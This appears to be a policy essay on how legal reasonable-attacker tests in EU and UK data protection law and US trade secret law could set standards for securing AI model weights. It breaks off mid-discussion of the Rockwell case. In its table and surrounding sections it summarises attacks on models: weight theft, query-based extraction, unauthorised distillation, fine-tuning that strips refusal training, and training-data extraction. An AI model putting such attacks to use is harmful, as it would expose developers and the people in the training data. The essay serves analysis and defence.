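# Legal reasonable-attacker standards as a basis for securing AI model weights

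## What a reasonable-attacker standard is and why model weights need one

A reasonable-attacker standard is a legal test that defines a duty or threshold by the attacker one should plausibly expect, rather than the strongest attacker imaginable. Several bodies of law contain similar tests. Under data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom, whether data counts as personal depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person from it. Trade secret law protects information only if its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Export control rules need a similar line between technology that a holder has kept from foreign parties and technology that has leaked to them.

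Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same sort of problem with their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. The open questions are how strong the protection must be, whom it must protect against, and when a developer may publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody appears to have proposed a full programme for applying the older legal tests to weights, so anyone making the case for one has to assemble it from statutes, security research and the history of attacks.

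### Weights, closed and open

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to the next layer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that each connection between units has a strength, often called a weight, and that training adjusts these strengths whenever the model makes mistakes. When training ends, most of what the developer paid for is in the weights.

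RAND (2024), a US research organisation, concentrated on weights because training a model costs far more than running it. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). At that rate, GPT-4's training bill would buy more than fifteen trillion tokens of output. The models are old now, but the difference explains the appeal of theft, since a thief pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, which is the plan of the layers, though RAND thinks an attacker might infer that from the structure of the weights.

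The loss of a weight file is permanent because the file is ordinary data that can be copied. An owner who finds and deletes a stolen copy still cannot know whether it was the only one. The same problem applies to published weights. According to Bengio and colleagues, hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone stored or rehosted. The developer also cannot make anyone install a repaired version. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, observed in 2024 that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests work. This gives an owner some control over how a copy is used, but no way to recover it.

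Developers keep the weights of closed-weight models to themselves and let anyone download the weights of open-weight models. They can keep a closed-weight model in-house, offer it through a chat application, let programmers send it requests through an application programming interface (API), or let customers train it further without giving them the weights. With an open-weight model, they may release only the weights or add the training code and data, with or without restrictions on use. "Open source" is therefore often the wrong name for a model released as weights alone.

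With open weights, researchers can examine a model, a small firm can adapt it to a minority language, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to anyone. The same access lets users remove the safeguards, and the developer has few ways to notice.

### Five attacks and the access each needs

People use "stealing a model" for several different acts. They need different access, and a law that reaches one may miss another.

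| Attack | What the attacker does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Copies the weight files by intrusion or through an insider | The developer's machines, premises, suppliers or staff |
| Model extraction | Recovers the parameters, or a close working copy, by querying the model | Query access |
| Distillation | Trains another model on the outputs so that it acquires similar abilities | A supply of outputs, usually through query access |
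| Fine-tuning attack | Trains the model further to remove safeguards or restore withheld abilities | The weights, or an interface for further training |
| Training-data extraction | Recovers text or personal data that the model memorised | Query access; a fine-tuning interface raises the risk |

Weight theft is the only one of the five that always starts with a breach of the developer's defences or trust. RAND listed 38 routes that could help a thief towards the weights, in nine groups, running from software that nobody had patched to bribery and armed break-in. (It counted extraction and distillation among the 38; the table keeps them apart because they need no break-in.)

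In model extraction, the attacker works from the outside. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes three methods. The first relies on the fact that the operations inside a network follow known formulas, so an attacker can choose inputs, record the outputs and solve for weights algebraically. The second uses machine learning to pick the most informative queries. The third reads physical side channels, such as a chip's electromagnetic emissions, which requires more than a customer's account. NIST reports a proof that exact extraction is impossible, so the most an attacker can realistically get is a model that performs about as well as the original. Even so, researchers have used queries to recover one layer of commercial language models, up to mathematical symmetries.

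In distillation, the attacker sends prompts to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a "student" model to imitate them, without needing the teacher's parameters. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, so distillation is an attack only when the developer hasn't given permission. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. Sending that many prompts looks much like ordinary customer use.

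A fine-tuning attack requires the ability to change a model's parameters, which NIST calls model control. Anyone with open weights has this ability, and customers of a fine-tuning service have it within limits. The attack works because models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and more training can undo this.

Training-data extraction harms the people whose information it reveals, while the developer may lose nothing. An attacker might supply the opening of a text from the model's training data and let the model continue it, sometimes revealing a person's email address or phone number. NIST notes that attackers who already know more can extract more. Because these attacks can expose personal data, data protection law is relevant to a subject that otherwise looks like industrial espionage.

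Attackers can also combine these attacks. A thief who has the files has model control too, and can start fine-tuning immediately. NIST regards model extraction as a frequent step towards other attacks, because an attacker who knows the weights can mount stronger ones.

### Secure against whom?

Whether model weights are secure depends on who is trying to steal them. Some cryptographic schemes can be proved secure under stated conditions, but NIST points out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work in practice. Limiting the number of queries, for instance, may stop a hobbyist from extracting a model, but NIST warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get round it. RAND, which sorts attackers into five classes by resources and capability, judged eight of its 38 attack routes infeasible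 for the lower three classes but feasible for at least one of the upper two.

BRE Global's *LPS 1175* (2020), a British standard for doors, shutters, fences and similar products, grades each product by the attack it withstands and has no grade for "secure". Each grade has a letter and a number. The letter, from A to H, stands for a tool kit and the number of attackers, which is one for kits A to E and two for F to H. The number is the minimum delay in minutes. A door rated C5 has withstood one tester with kit C for five minutes, counting only the time the tools are in use.

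Suppose a jeweller is choosing a shutter. Security Magazine's *The Thinking Behind Recent Changes in LPS 1175* describes a similar case, in which an expensive city shop should expect professionals with grinders but may need only two minutes' resistance because the street is urban, while another site needs five or ten. The scale has no two-minute grade, so the jeweller would presumably buy a three-minute shutter. One could write the jeweller's duty in three ways.

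The first option is to demand protection against the strongest conceivable attacker. For a jeweller's shop, that means withstanding explosives and a truck driven through the front, both of which LPS 1175 leaves out of its tests. Customers would struggle to enter a shop built to that standard. RAND's list of attacks on weights extends to military takeover, but commercial models also have to serve customers, so they must stay available online and cannot be fully isolated. Still, the demand is easier to justify for weights than for watches, because the loss is permanent and may harm people who never dealt with the developer. States are also a real threat. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that AI laboratories face nation-state threats beyond what any single company can handle. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for firms that sell AI security,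 but the difficulty is clear without relying on their judgment. It is hard to see how a court would apply a duty that no company could meet alone.

A fixed checklist goes to the other extreme and specifies which lock, shutter and type of alarm to fit. This is very useful because the owner knows what to buy and the inspector knows what to check, but checklists go out of date. Hilson, in *Security Perimeters*, complains that one resistance class of the European standard EN 1627 still refers only to a 14.4-volt drill, and that the power tools in the classes above it run on mains electricity, even though thieves can now buy capable battery-powered cutters for under £200. The standard does include the drill, though Hilson is sales and marketing director of an access-management company and has an interest in stricter specifications.

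The remaining way is to ask what kind of burglar this shop should expect, given the tools on sale this year. That burglar could be a capable one. According to Counter Terror Business, an earlier issue of LPS 1175 assumed that intruders had full knowledge of the product and put in effort in proportion to the prize. A reasonable-attacker standard works the same way. The cost of protection rises and falls with the threat, and the standard can tighten as tools improve without anyone redrafting the rule.

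The weakness of a reasonable-attacker standard is that someone has to define the expected attacker, and whoever pays for the security would prefer a weak one. AI developers already make this choice for themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, amended a footnote to one of its security standards. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers covered, but the amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. This narrowed the company's commitment, whether or not its actual security changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since replaced that version.

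Even an honest estimate will probably understate the expected attacker's abilities if it is based on newspaper reports. RAND argues that public cases are only a subset of attacks, that most long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years, and that the most advanced operations are the least likely to come to light.

### Seven questions for each law

"Reasonable" can hide very different attackers. These questions bring the differences out.

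1. Who is the attacker? The jeweller worries mostly about strangers. A weight thief may have a staff badge, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.
2. What money, time, skill and access does the attacker have? Price is a slippery measure. RAND notes that states build tools once and use them many times, so a single attack costs them far less than the total bill for developing it would suggest.
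3. May the attacker break the law? If a test counts only lawful means, burglary and hacking drop out of it, and what a paying customer can do with query access may be all that is left.
4. Does motive count? One test might presume that somebody will try. Another might require a reason to think that anyone would bother.
5. Does the test move with technology, and on what date does a court apply it? A guard can fit a better lock next year. Weights published last year stay published when the tools for misusing them improve.
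6. Who must prove compliance? Outsiders rarely see a developer's security, so a rule that leaves the proof to them may seldom bite.
7. Whose losses count? The candidates include the developer's investment, the privacy of people in the training data, the security of a state and the safety of the general public. A developer who counts only the first will stop spending on security sooner than one who must count them all.

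### Guarding weights and publishing them

A developer must decide whether to publish a model's weights and, if it keeps them closed, how strongly to guard them. These two decisions are easy to confuse, and the developer can revisit the first at any time.

A developer deciding how to guard model weights must ask how much effort the defences should demand from an attacker who tries to break in or extract the model through its own interface. The developer can add controls later as the model or the threat changes. Deciding whether to release the weights instead depends on what someone with bad intentions could do after downloading the model and removing its safeguards, and a release can't be undone. RAND argues that securing particular copies has no value after publication, so the decision to publish should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. NTIA's *Policy Approaches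 and Recommendations*, part of the agency's 2024 report on open weights, treated publication as a policy question in its own right. It compared restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness, and it recommended against restriction.

The decision to release a model's weights also has its own measure, marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues caution that marginal risk is hard to estimate and that a series of small increases can add up to a large one. The measure only partly applies to securing weights. If an equally capable model is already free to download, the theft of a closed one may add little to the public danger, but the developer still loses its investment.

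Decisions about whether to publish weights and how well to guard them constrain each other. Bengio and colleagues expect stolen closed weights to pose risks similar to those of published ones, possibly without any of the mitigations, since a thief has no reputation or licence to protect. They don't draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow that a developer who withholds weights because publishing them would be dangerous has a public duty to guard them well. This reasoning doesn't apply to a developer who withholds weights only to make money, who could treat the level of security as a business decision.

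## How data protection law defines a likely attacker

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has two tests that depend on what an attacker might do, and people often confuse them. Recital 26, in the law's preamble, helps determine whether information is personal data. Article 32 sets the level of security that personal data requires. The "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, is mainly responsible for applying both tests.

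| | Recital 26 | Article 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could someone identify a person from this information? | Is the security good enough for the risk? |
| Whose costs count | Those of whoever tries to identify the person | Those of the organisation protecting the data |
| If the answer is no | The information is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply to it | The organisation has broken the law and may owe compensation |

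Article 32 of the GDPR does not require a developer to secure model weights that contain no personal data, so leaving them on an unlocked laptop would not breach the regulation.

### Which means of identification count

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, a person is identifiable if the controller or anyone else could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used". Whether a means qualifies depends on objective factors such as the cost and time required for identification, given the available technology and how it is developing. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted the phrase in several cases, three of which show how the test works. Two of those three arose under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but the CJEU interprets that regulation's definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's.

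The oldest of the three is the CJEU's *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), which arose under the GDPR's predecessor. Breyer had visited German federal websites, most of which logged each visitor's IP address (the number that identifies a computer on the internet) to help the authorities fend off and prosecute attackers. His address was dynamic, meaning it changed with each new connection, and only his internet provider could link it to him. German scholars disagreed about whether the address was personal data. On an "objective" view it was, because somebody could identify him. On a "relative" view it was personal data for the provider but not for the websites, which could not identify him without disproportionate effort.

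The CJEU ruled that a visitor's IP address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help, even if the operator doesn't hold the identifying information itself, as the court summarised in *The operator of a website may have a legitimate interest* (2016). The court also ruled, and has repeated since, that a means does not count if the law prohibits the identification, or if identification is impossible in practice because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, so that the risk "appears in reality to be insignificant".

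The second case, the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024* (2024), usually called *OC v Commission*, tested that limit against a real investigator. The EU's anti-fraud office had issued a press release about a Greek scientist it accused of fraud. The release left out her name but gave her gender, her nationality, the funding agency, the size of the grant (around €1.1 million) and the fact that her father worked at the same university. A German journalist worked out who she was and named her on Twitter. The lower court held that she was not identifiable, because the journalist was a specialist with outside knowledge, not an "average reader".

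The CJEU overturned this. It reasoned that authorities write press releases for journalists, and that the regulation places no conditions on who must be able to identify the person. The funding agency's website described some 70 projects hosted in Greece, and looking through them was not a disproportionate effort, especially as an accusation of fraud gives readers a reason to look. The scientist did not have to prove that anyone had identified her. The journalist's success did not settle the matter by itself, because the court still had to examine how hard the task was. The lower court awarded her €50,000 when the case returned to it, according to LexisNexis's *CJEU clarifies indirect identifiability* (2025).

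In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the CJEU considered whether the same file can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether it owed them compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random 33-digit code in place of the author's identity. Only the SRB could match codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions, argued that the comments were personal data for everybody because a key linking codes to people existed.

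The CJEU disagreed. For Deloitte, the comments might be anonymous if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters another way, such as by cross-checking. This is close to the relative view from *Breyer*. But if a holder passes the data on, and nobody can rule out that the next recipient has reasonable means of identifying people, the data is personal for that transfer and for whatever the recipient does with it. A controller therefore has to consider everyone who might receive the data.

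Politicians may yet change the definition that the court was interpreting. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital law. Under the Commission's definition, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. This would have removed much of the qualification in the SRB case. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) recounts that more than 130 civil society organisations and unions warned that the Omnibus was the largest rollback of digital rights the EU had attempted.

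The member states' governments did not accept it. They announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the GDPR's existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation (replacing identities with codes, as the SRB did). The Council must still negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. For now, the existing definition and the court's interpretation of it apply.

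### The attackers a controller must consider

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the GDPR applied consistently across Europe, turned these rulings into practical advice in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB adopted this draft for public consultation on 7 July 2026, and its wording may change. The guidelines go further than the court in describing who the attacker might be.

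The EDPB first considers which means of identification can be excluded because they are impossible, take disproportionate effort or are prohibited by law. The CJEU treats disproportionate effort as one reason why identification may be impossible in practice, while the EDPB lists it separately, but this probably makes little difference. For data to be anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant, though it need not be zero. If someone has already identified the person, the data is plainly personal and there is no need to estimate this likelihood.

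"Means" covers everything from reading a document to running very complex analyses, and it includes other people's skills. In one of the EDPB's examples, a controller wants to share data with a business partner and discovers a technique that would re-identify the people in it. The partner could not carry out the technique itself but could easily hire someone who can, so the technique counts. The test is whether all the steps are likely to be completed, from getting the data to finding the missing information to doing the analysis, even if the person who starts lacks the skill to finish.

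The draft then names the parties who might be relevant:

- the controller itself and any organisation that receives the data
- rogue employees
- partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours of the people in the data, who may know a lot about them but often have little access to the data
- investigative journalists, especially where the data concerns public figures
- domestic law enforcement and intelligence agencies, with their legal powers, money, computing power and experts
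- foreign intelligence agencies, which have similar resources and may not be bound by the same laws
- unethical companies that exploit legal loopholes
- cybercriminals, who simply break the law.

The list includes both insiders and states, but the EDPB adds in a footnote that a controller need not consider every party in every case. Which parties count depends on the circumstances, in particular who might receive the data directly or indirectly. The controller can leave out a party that cannot access the data, has no meaningful connection to anyone who can, and is unlikely to receive it from them. A foreign intelligence agency is therefore a possible attacker under the draft, but whether it is a likely one has to be argued case by case.

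For each relevant party, the controller considers objective factors: the properties of the data, the context and any access restrictions, the extra information the party would need, the time and money needed to get it, and the technology. The EDPB includes "reasonably foreseeable technological developments", so the controller must consider more than current technology.

The likelihood of re-identification typically rises over time, as techniques improve and more information becomes available for matching. If that likelihood stops being insignificant, data that used to be anonymous becomes personal again, and the controller is accountable for what it does with that data from then on. The EDPB recommends periodic reassessment and a safety margin for attackers' growing abilities. It observes that most documented techniques already run on ordinary hardware at modest cost, and it expects AI agents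 to cut the time and expense further. The remaining obstacle is often finding additional information scattered across several places, and AI can help with that too.

### When illegal means count

The CJEU's formula excludes means that the law prohibits. Read literally, it would exclude hackers, since hacking is a crime. The EDPB instead treats the exclusion as an assumption that people will obey the law. People generally do, and the law effectively restrained the parties in the court's cases. But a controller must drop the assumption when there is enough evidence of a concrete risk that somebody will break the law.

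Four kinds of evidence, among others, can suggest that someone might break a legal prohibition. The authorities may fail to monitor or enforce it, or the penalties may be too weak to deter anyone. The gains from breaking it may outweigh the costs and risks. The data may be especially vulnerable because it is poorly protected. People may also have broken the same prohibition before in comparable situations.

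In an example from the EDPB, a media company wants to share some information with a local public authority. It has processed the information so that nobody can identify the people in it without the original sources, which only the company has. It wants to keep those originals on its servers, where the network security is becoming outdated.

The company first considers whether the authority could identify anyone. To do so, the authority would have to break into the company's servers, which is illegal, and it is a public body that respects the rule of law. The risk of identification is therefore insignificant, so the information is anonymous for the authority.

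The company then considers outsiders who might intercept the shared information. Some of them are beyond the effective reach of EU law. Intruders have already broken into this company's systems and those of other media companies several times. Because the company's security is outdated, the same outsiders could probably also hack its servers and take the originals. They would then have both the originals and the shared information, so the shared information is not anonymous for them. The company decides to upgrade its network security and then repeat the assessment.

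Three of the four kinds of evidence are present here: weak enforcement, vulnerable data and earlier breaches. The company doesn't need to know who the hackers are or what they want. More surprisingly, the legal status of the shared information depends on the condition of a server that never leaves the company. Good security can make the information anonymous, and neglect can make it personal again. (The originals remain personal data for the company throughout, so it cannot use this to escape the GDPR altogether.)

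The draft is less clear about how far good security helps. In one paragraph the EDPB writes that if data has appropriate security controls, access counts as a reasonably likely means only for authorised users. Yet in a later example, a research institute with state-of-the-art security still assumes, "out of caution", that a table of medical data could leak over a long period. It therefore counts hackers, accidental recipients and anyone they pass the table to among the people with access. It excludes the patients' acquaintances, because a leak is already unlikely and the leaked table is extremely unlikely to reach them. The two passages can be reconciled if the example is read as adding a safety margin. But for a developer with excellent security and a file that many people want, the outcome could depend on which passage applies, and the final version should settle this.

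A contract is a much weaker barrier than a law. The EDPB does not treat a recipient's contractual promise never to re-identify anyone as a legal prohibition, even though it binds the parties, because they can revise or ignore the contract. Reliable, verifiable and enforceable contract terms can support technical measures, but a controller should not rely on them alone.

### One attacker at a time, or all of them together

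A controller who follows all of this must assess separately what each relevant party could do. The EDPB calls this the contextual approach, and it is the one that reflects the legal standard. Its weakness is that the controller may not know that some party holds a database that would make people in the data identifiable, and so may wrongly declare the data anonymous.

The EDPB offers a simplified approach for controllers who want something easier or safer, which ignores the differences between parties. The controller asks whether anyone could re-identify people if they had the necessary access, information and resources. If not, the data is safely anonymous. If so, the controller can treat the data as personal or switch to the contextual approach to see whether the method of re-identification is realistic. In one example, a controller finds that a dataset would identify people only when combined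 with certain other medical information. Under the simplified approach, this data is not anonymous, but a controller using the contextual approach would go on to ask who could actually get that medical information.

The simplified approach resembles planning for the strongest conceivable attacker. The EDPB keeps it voluntary and does not treat it as an alternative legal standard, so the law still requires controllers to plan only for likely attackers. Outsiders cannot use the approach to prove that a controller broke the law, because it may overstate the likelihood of an attack.

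### The UK's motivated intruder

The United Kingdom kept Recital 26 in its version of the GDPR, but its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), starts from a single imagined attacker. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, an organisation must consider what a "motivated intruder" could do to identify someone from supposedly anonymous information. The intruder is reasonably competent, has appropriate resources such as the internet, libraries and public documents, and uses investigative techniques such as questioning people who may know more. The tribunal that hears information rights appeals also uses this test.

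This basic intruder sounds like a persistent amateur, and would not threaten a well-defended data centre. But the ICO's examples include stalkers, industrial spies and researchers trying to prove a point, and it asks organisations to consider whether such people might use specialist resources. Depending on what the data is worth to them, intruders may acquire special equipment or commit crimes. For financial data, confidential files and other high-value data, organisations should consider intruders with "stronger capabilities, tools and resources". The ICO does not say how much stronger, so each organisation must decide for itself how capable an intruder to assume.

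The UK and EU regulators both reject the argument that nobody would try to identify people from the data, but in different ways. The ICO assumes that the attacker has a motive, then adjusts the assumed attacker according to how strong that motive is. The motives it lists are malice, money, mischief, news value, politics, curiosity and the wish to demonstrate an attack. Motive can also change over time. In one example, a public authority releases statistics about a programme for three years and refuses in the fourth, partly because a high-profile event has given people a reason to identify the participants.

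The EDPB warns controllers against relying on "lack of motivation" at all. Motives are hard to assess objectively, they change, and people do not always act on them. Someone may also identify a person by accident, through negligence, or because outside circumstances force them to. Controllers may instead consider the data's value to an attacker, to the extent that it offsets the effort of re-identification, and the risks the attacker would run.

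The difference could matter for model weights. A thief who copies a model probably wants its abilities and has no interest in the people whose details it memorised, but gets those details anyway. This thief doesn't closely match the ICO's intruder, who by definition wants to identify somebody, though the ICO also tells organisations to consider hacking and rogue employees. The EDPB's approach covers the thief more easily, because a controller can't dismiss someone merely for lacking an interest in personal data. Neither regulator discusses this case, so this is only how their general reasoning would seem to apply.

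The UK test may change. The ICO put its guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the December 2025 version described here still included the review notice.

### Personal data inside the weights

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous once training ends. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Some models clearly contain personal data because that is their purpose, such as one fine-tuned to mimic a particular person's voice. Even when the developer did not intend this, information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. The parameters represent statistical relationships rather than readable records, but someone may still be able to recover the original information from them.

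A regulator can accept that a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, and that someone obtains such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The EDPB assesses both using the Recital 26 test, with its objective factors adapted to AI. These include the characteristics of the training data, the training procedure and the context in which the developer releases the model. The regulator should also check whether the developer considered unintended third parties who might gain access, which would include a weight thief. The regulator may expect different levels of testing for a public model and an internal one.

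Direct extraction makes the test harder to pass. A developer can filter a chatbot's answers so that it refuses to give out phone numbers, which may make users less likely to obtain personal data through queries. But the filter may do nothing against someone who has the weights and can bypass it. The EDPB therefore wants regulators to consider direct access to the model as well as the protections around it.

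It is harder to say what "insignificant" requires in practice, because the formula sets no numerical threshold. The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", which could mean each person's risk taken separately or the risk that anyone's data is extracted. Suppose, for illustration, that a model learned from data about 100 million people and that each of them faces a one-in-a-million chance of extraction. Each person's risk looks insignificant, but the expected number of people whose data an attacker could extract is 100. The draft guidelines lean towards the first reading, because anonymisation must make the likelihood insignificant for all the people in a dataset. But the EDPB also writes there that a technique can succeed even if it works against only one person. A developer of a large model would want to know which of these a regulator will emphasise.

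The EDPB does not count a lucky guess as extraction. In another of its examples, someone infers the salaries of all the employees of a big organisation and gets only one right with significant confidence, but cannot tell which one. The technique fails because it does not let the attacker single anybody out.

A related problem is distinguishing the information a model retains about a particular person from what can be inferred about people in general. The EDPB proposes comparing two products of the same process *A*, one made from the original data *D* and the other from *D′*, the same data without any records about a man called John Smith. If someone can infer a fact about Smith equally well from *A(D)* and *A(D′)*, the inference comes from general patterns and not from his records. If the inference works only with *A(D)*, it depends on his records, and *A(D)* relates to him.

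The EDPB describes the comparison for anonymisation in general, but it also applies its rules on inference to AI models. For a model, *A* would be the training process and *A(D)* the weights. The comparison would require training the model again without Smith, and no developer will pay for that each time someone complains. The EDPB's fallback is to show that the inference could have come from general knowledge or information about the population at large. This is easy if the inference is that Smith likes green, because most people do, but much harder if it is his phone number.

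The EDPB points out that passing a test against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. It lists several that developers should consider, including membership inference (finding out whether someone's data was in the training set) and the regurgitation of training text. Researchers have measured how cheaply some of these attacks work, and their results bear on what is "reasonably likely". The developer must demonstrate compliance, ideally with documents that include the threat model, the tests and their results. If the regulator cannot confirm from these that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has failed in this duty.

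The EDPB's opinion addresses personal data in a model's weights, not the model's capabilities. The GDPR could therefore apply in full to a weak chatbot that repeats one private address, but it would not apply to a model that could help someone build a biological weapon if no personal data can be recovered from it, because that model would be anonymous. The opinion's account of attackers may still be useful to someone writing a rule about dangerous models.

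### What Article 32 requires

If a model is not anonymous, its weights contain personal data, and Article 32 should apply to the weight file as it would to a customer database. The controller must take technical and organisational measures that give "a level of security appropriate to the risk", considering the state of the art, the cost of implementation, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people. The article mentions encryption and regular testing as possible measures. It doesn't list attackers or describe a hypothetical intruder, so the controller has to use its risk assessment to decide what attacker to expect.

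The leading case arose after the Bulgarian media revealed in July 2019 that hackers had broken into the systems of the National Revenue Agency and that personal data had appeared on the internet. The breach affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred sued. One of them asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) for the fear that criminals might use her data to blackmail or even kidnap her. A Bulgarian court dismissed her claim because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. The agency argued that it could not be liable for a malicious attack by outsiders.

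In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the CJEU held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inappropriate, because the GDPR sets up a system for managing risk and does not require anyone to prevent every breach. But in a claim for damages, the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. The court reasoned that controllers will do more to prevent breaches if they carry this burden, and that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove what happened inside someone else's computer systems.

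The CJEU also told national courts how to judge the measures. A court first identifies the risks of a breach and their possible consequences for people, considering likelihood and severity. It then examines whether the measures were appropriate to those risks, given the state of the art and the costs. The court must look at what the controller actually did and what effect it had, not just at the controller's security policy. An expert report can help, but a rule that always required one, or that bound the court to accept its conclusion, could undermine the claimant's rights. Approved codes of conduct and certificates can also serve as evidence.

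When criminals cause the damage, a controller escapes liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible, for instance because any failure on its part did not cause the harm. The CJEU also accepted that a victim's fear of future misuse can be damage in itself.

A developer that lost a model containing personal data would be in the agency's position. It would have to disclose its security measures to a court, which addresses the complaint that outsiders can rarely see how well a developer guards its weights. It could defend itself by showing that appropriate measures would not have stopped the attack. This would be difficult if it had planned only for amateurs when its risk assessment should have included professional criminals.

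The court would still be assessing the wrong harm for AI safety purposes. The two-stage assessment counts only the risks of a personal data breach, so a developer could justify modest security for a very capable model that had memorised only a few email addresses. A lawyer could try to argue that Article 32 also protects people harmed by a cyberattack that used a stolen model, because it refers to the rights and freedoms of "natural persons" and not only of the people in the data. But this argument has to treat that harm as a consequence of the loss of personal data, when it would have happened even if the model had memorised no personal data.

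## How trade secret law defines reasonable protection

Trade secret law protects a developer's investment in a model, whether or not the weights contain personal data. Sarah Tishler, a trade secrets litigator, writes in Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that the weights of leading models "comfortably satisfy" the legal definition of a trade secret. But the definition requires the owner to make some effort to keep the information secret, and the law forbids only some ways of learning it.

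### A condition for suing

The US federal definition is in section 1839 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021). A model jury instruction, the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, divides it into three elements:

- The information is actually secret. People who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means.
- The owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret.
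- The information has economic value because it is secret.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) lets owners sue in federal court on this basis. EU Directive 2016/943 defines a trade secret in much the same way, and neither definition describes an attacker. Under the directive, the information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret.

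Trade secret law makes reasonable measures a condition for protection, not a duty owed to the public, and this is its main difference from Article 32 of the GDPR. A developer that leaves its weights unguarded doesn't break trade secret law, but it may be unable to sue whoever copies them. If a criminal later uses the stolen model to harm someone, the victim has no trade secret claim against the developer for its carelessness.

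The owner also has to prove that the secret exists, which includes proving that the owner took reasonable measures to protect it. A developer therefore has to disclose its security to a court only if it sues, and it can avoid doing so by keeping a theft quiet.

### duPont and the unfinished plant

In March 1969 DuPont was building a plant in Beaumont, Texas, to make methanol by a secret, unpatented process. The finished building would have hidden much of the process, but during construction parts of it were visible from directly above. Two local photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, flew over and took sixteen photographs for a client they refused to name. DuPont's employees noticed the aircraft circling and traced the photographers by that afternoon. DuPont sued, alleging that a skilled person could work out the process from the photographs.

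The Christophers argued that they had done nothing unlawful, since they had stayed in public airspace, broken no aviation rule, deceived nobody and betrayed no confidence. Earlier trade secret cases had all involved a trespass, some other illegal act or a breach of confidence. Judge Goldberg (1970) rejected the defence in *E.I. duPont deNemours Co. v. Christopher*, writing for a federal appeals court that had to predict how Texas courts would rule. Texas had adopted a general rule against discovering a secret by "improper means", and a method can be improper without breaking any other law if it falls below accepted standards of commercial morality.

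DuPont could have covered the site with a temporary roof, but Goldberg thought this would be an enormous expense "to prevent nothing more than a school boy's trick". He wrote that a court may expect an owner to put up ordinary fences and roofs, but that "an impenetrable fortress is an unreasonable requirement". He reasoned partly that companies will invent less if they must spend too much on stopping spies. Owners therefore need not guard against espionage that they could not reasonably have anticipated, detected or prevented. The appeals court decided only that DuPont had a valid claim to take to trial.

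An owner need not prevent every attack that is cheap and ordinary. Hiring an aircraft and a camera was not exotic in 1969, and the judge called it a schoolboy's trick. The court still excused DuPont from guarding against it because a roof was expensive and the flight was wrongful. Under data protection law, by contrast, a method of identifying people is more likely to be taken into account if it is cheap.

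### Rockwell and the cost of secrecy

The cost of precautions was central to *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), an appeals court judgment by Judge Richard Posner. Rockwell made newspaper printing presses and sometimes hired outside machine shops to make spare parts. It had to give them drawings showing each part's dimensions, materials and method of manufacture. Two Rockwell employees later joined DEV, a competitor. A Rockwell security guard had caught one of them removing drawings from the plant. DEV turned out to have 100 of Rockwell's drawings. It said it had got them lawfully from customers or machine shops, but could not show which.

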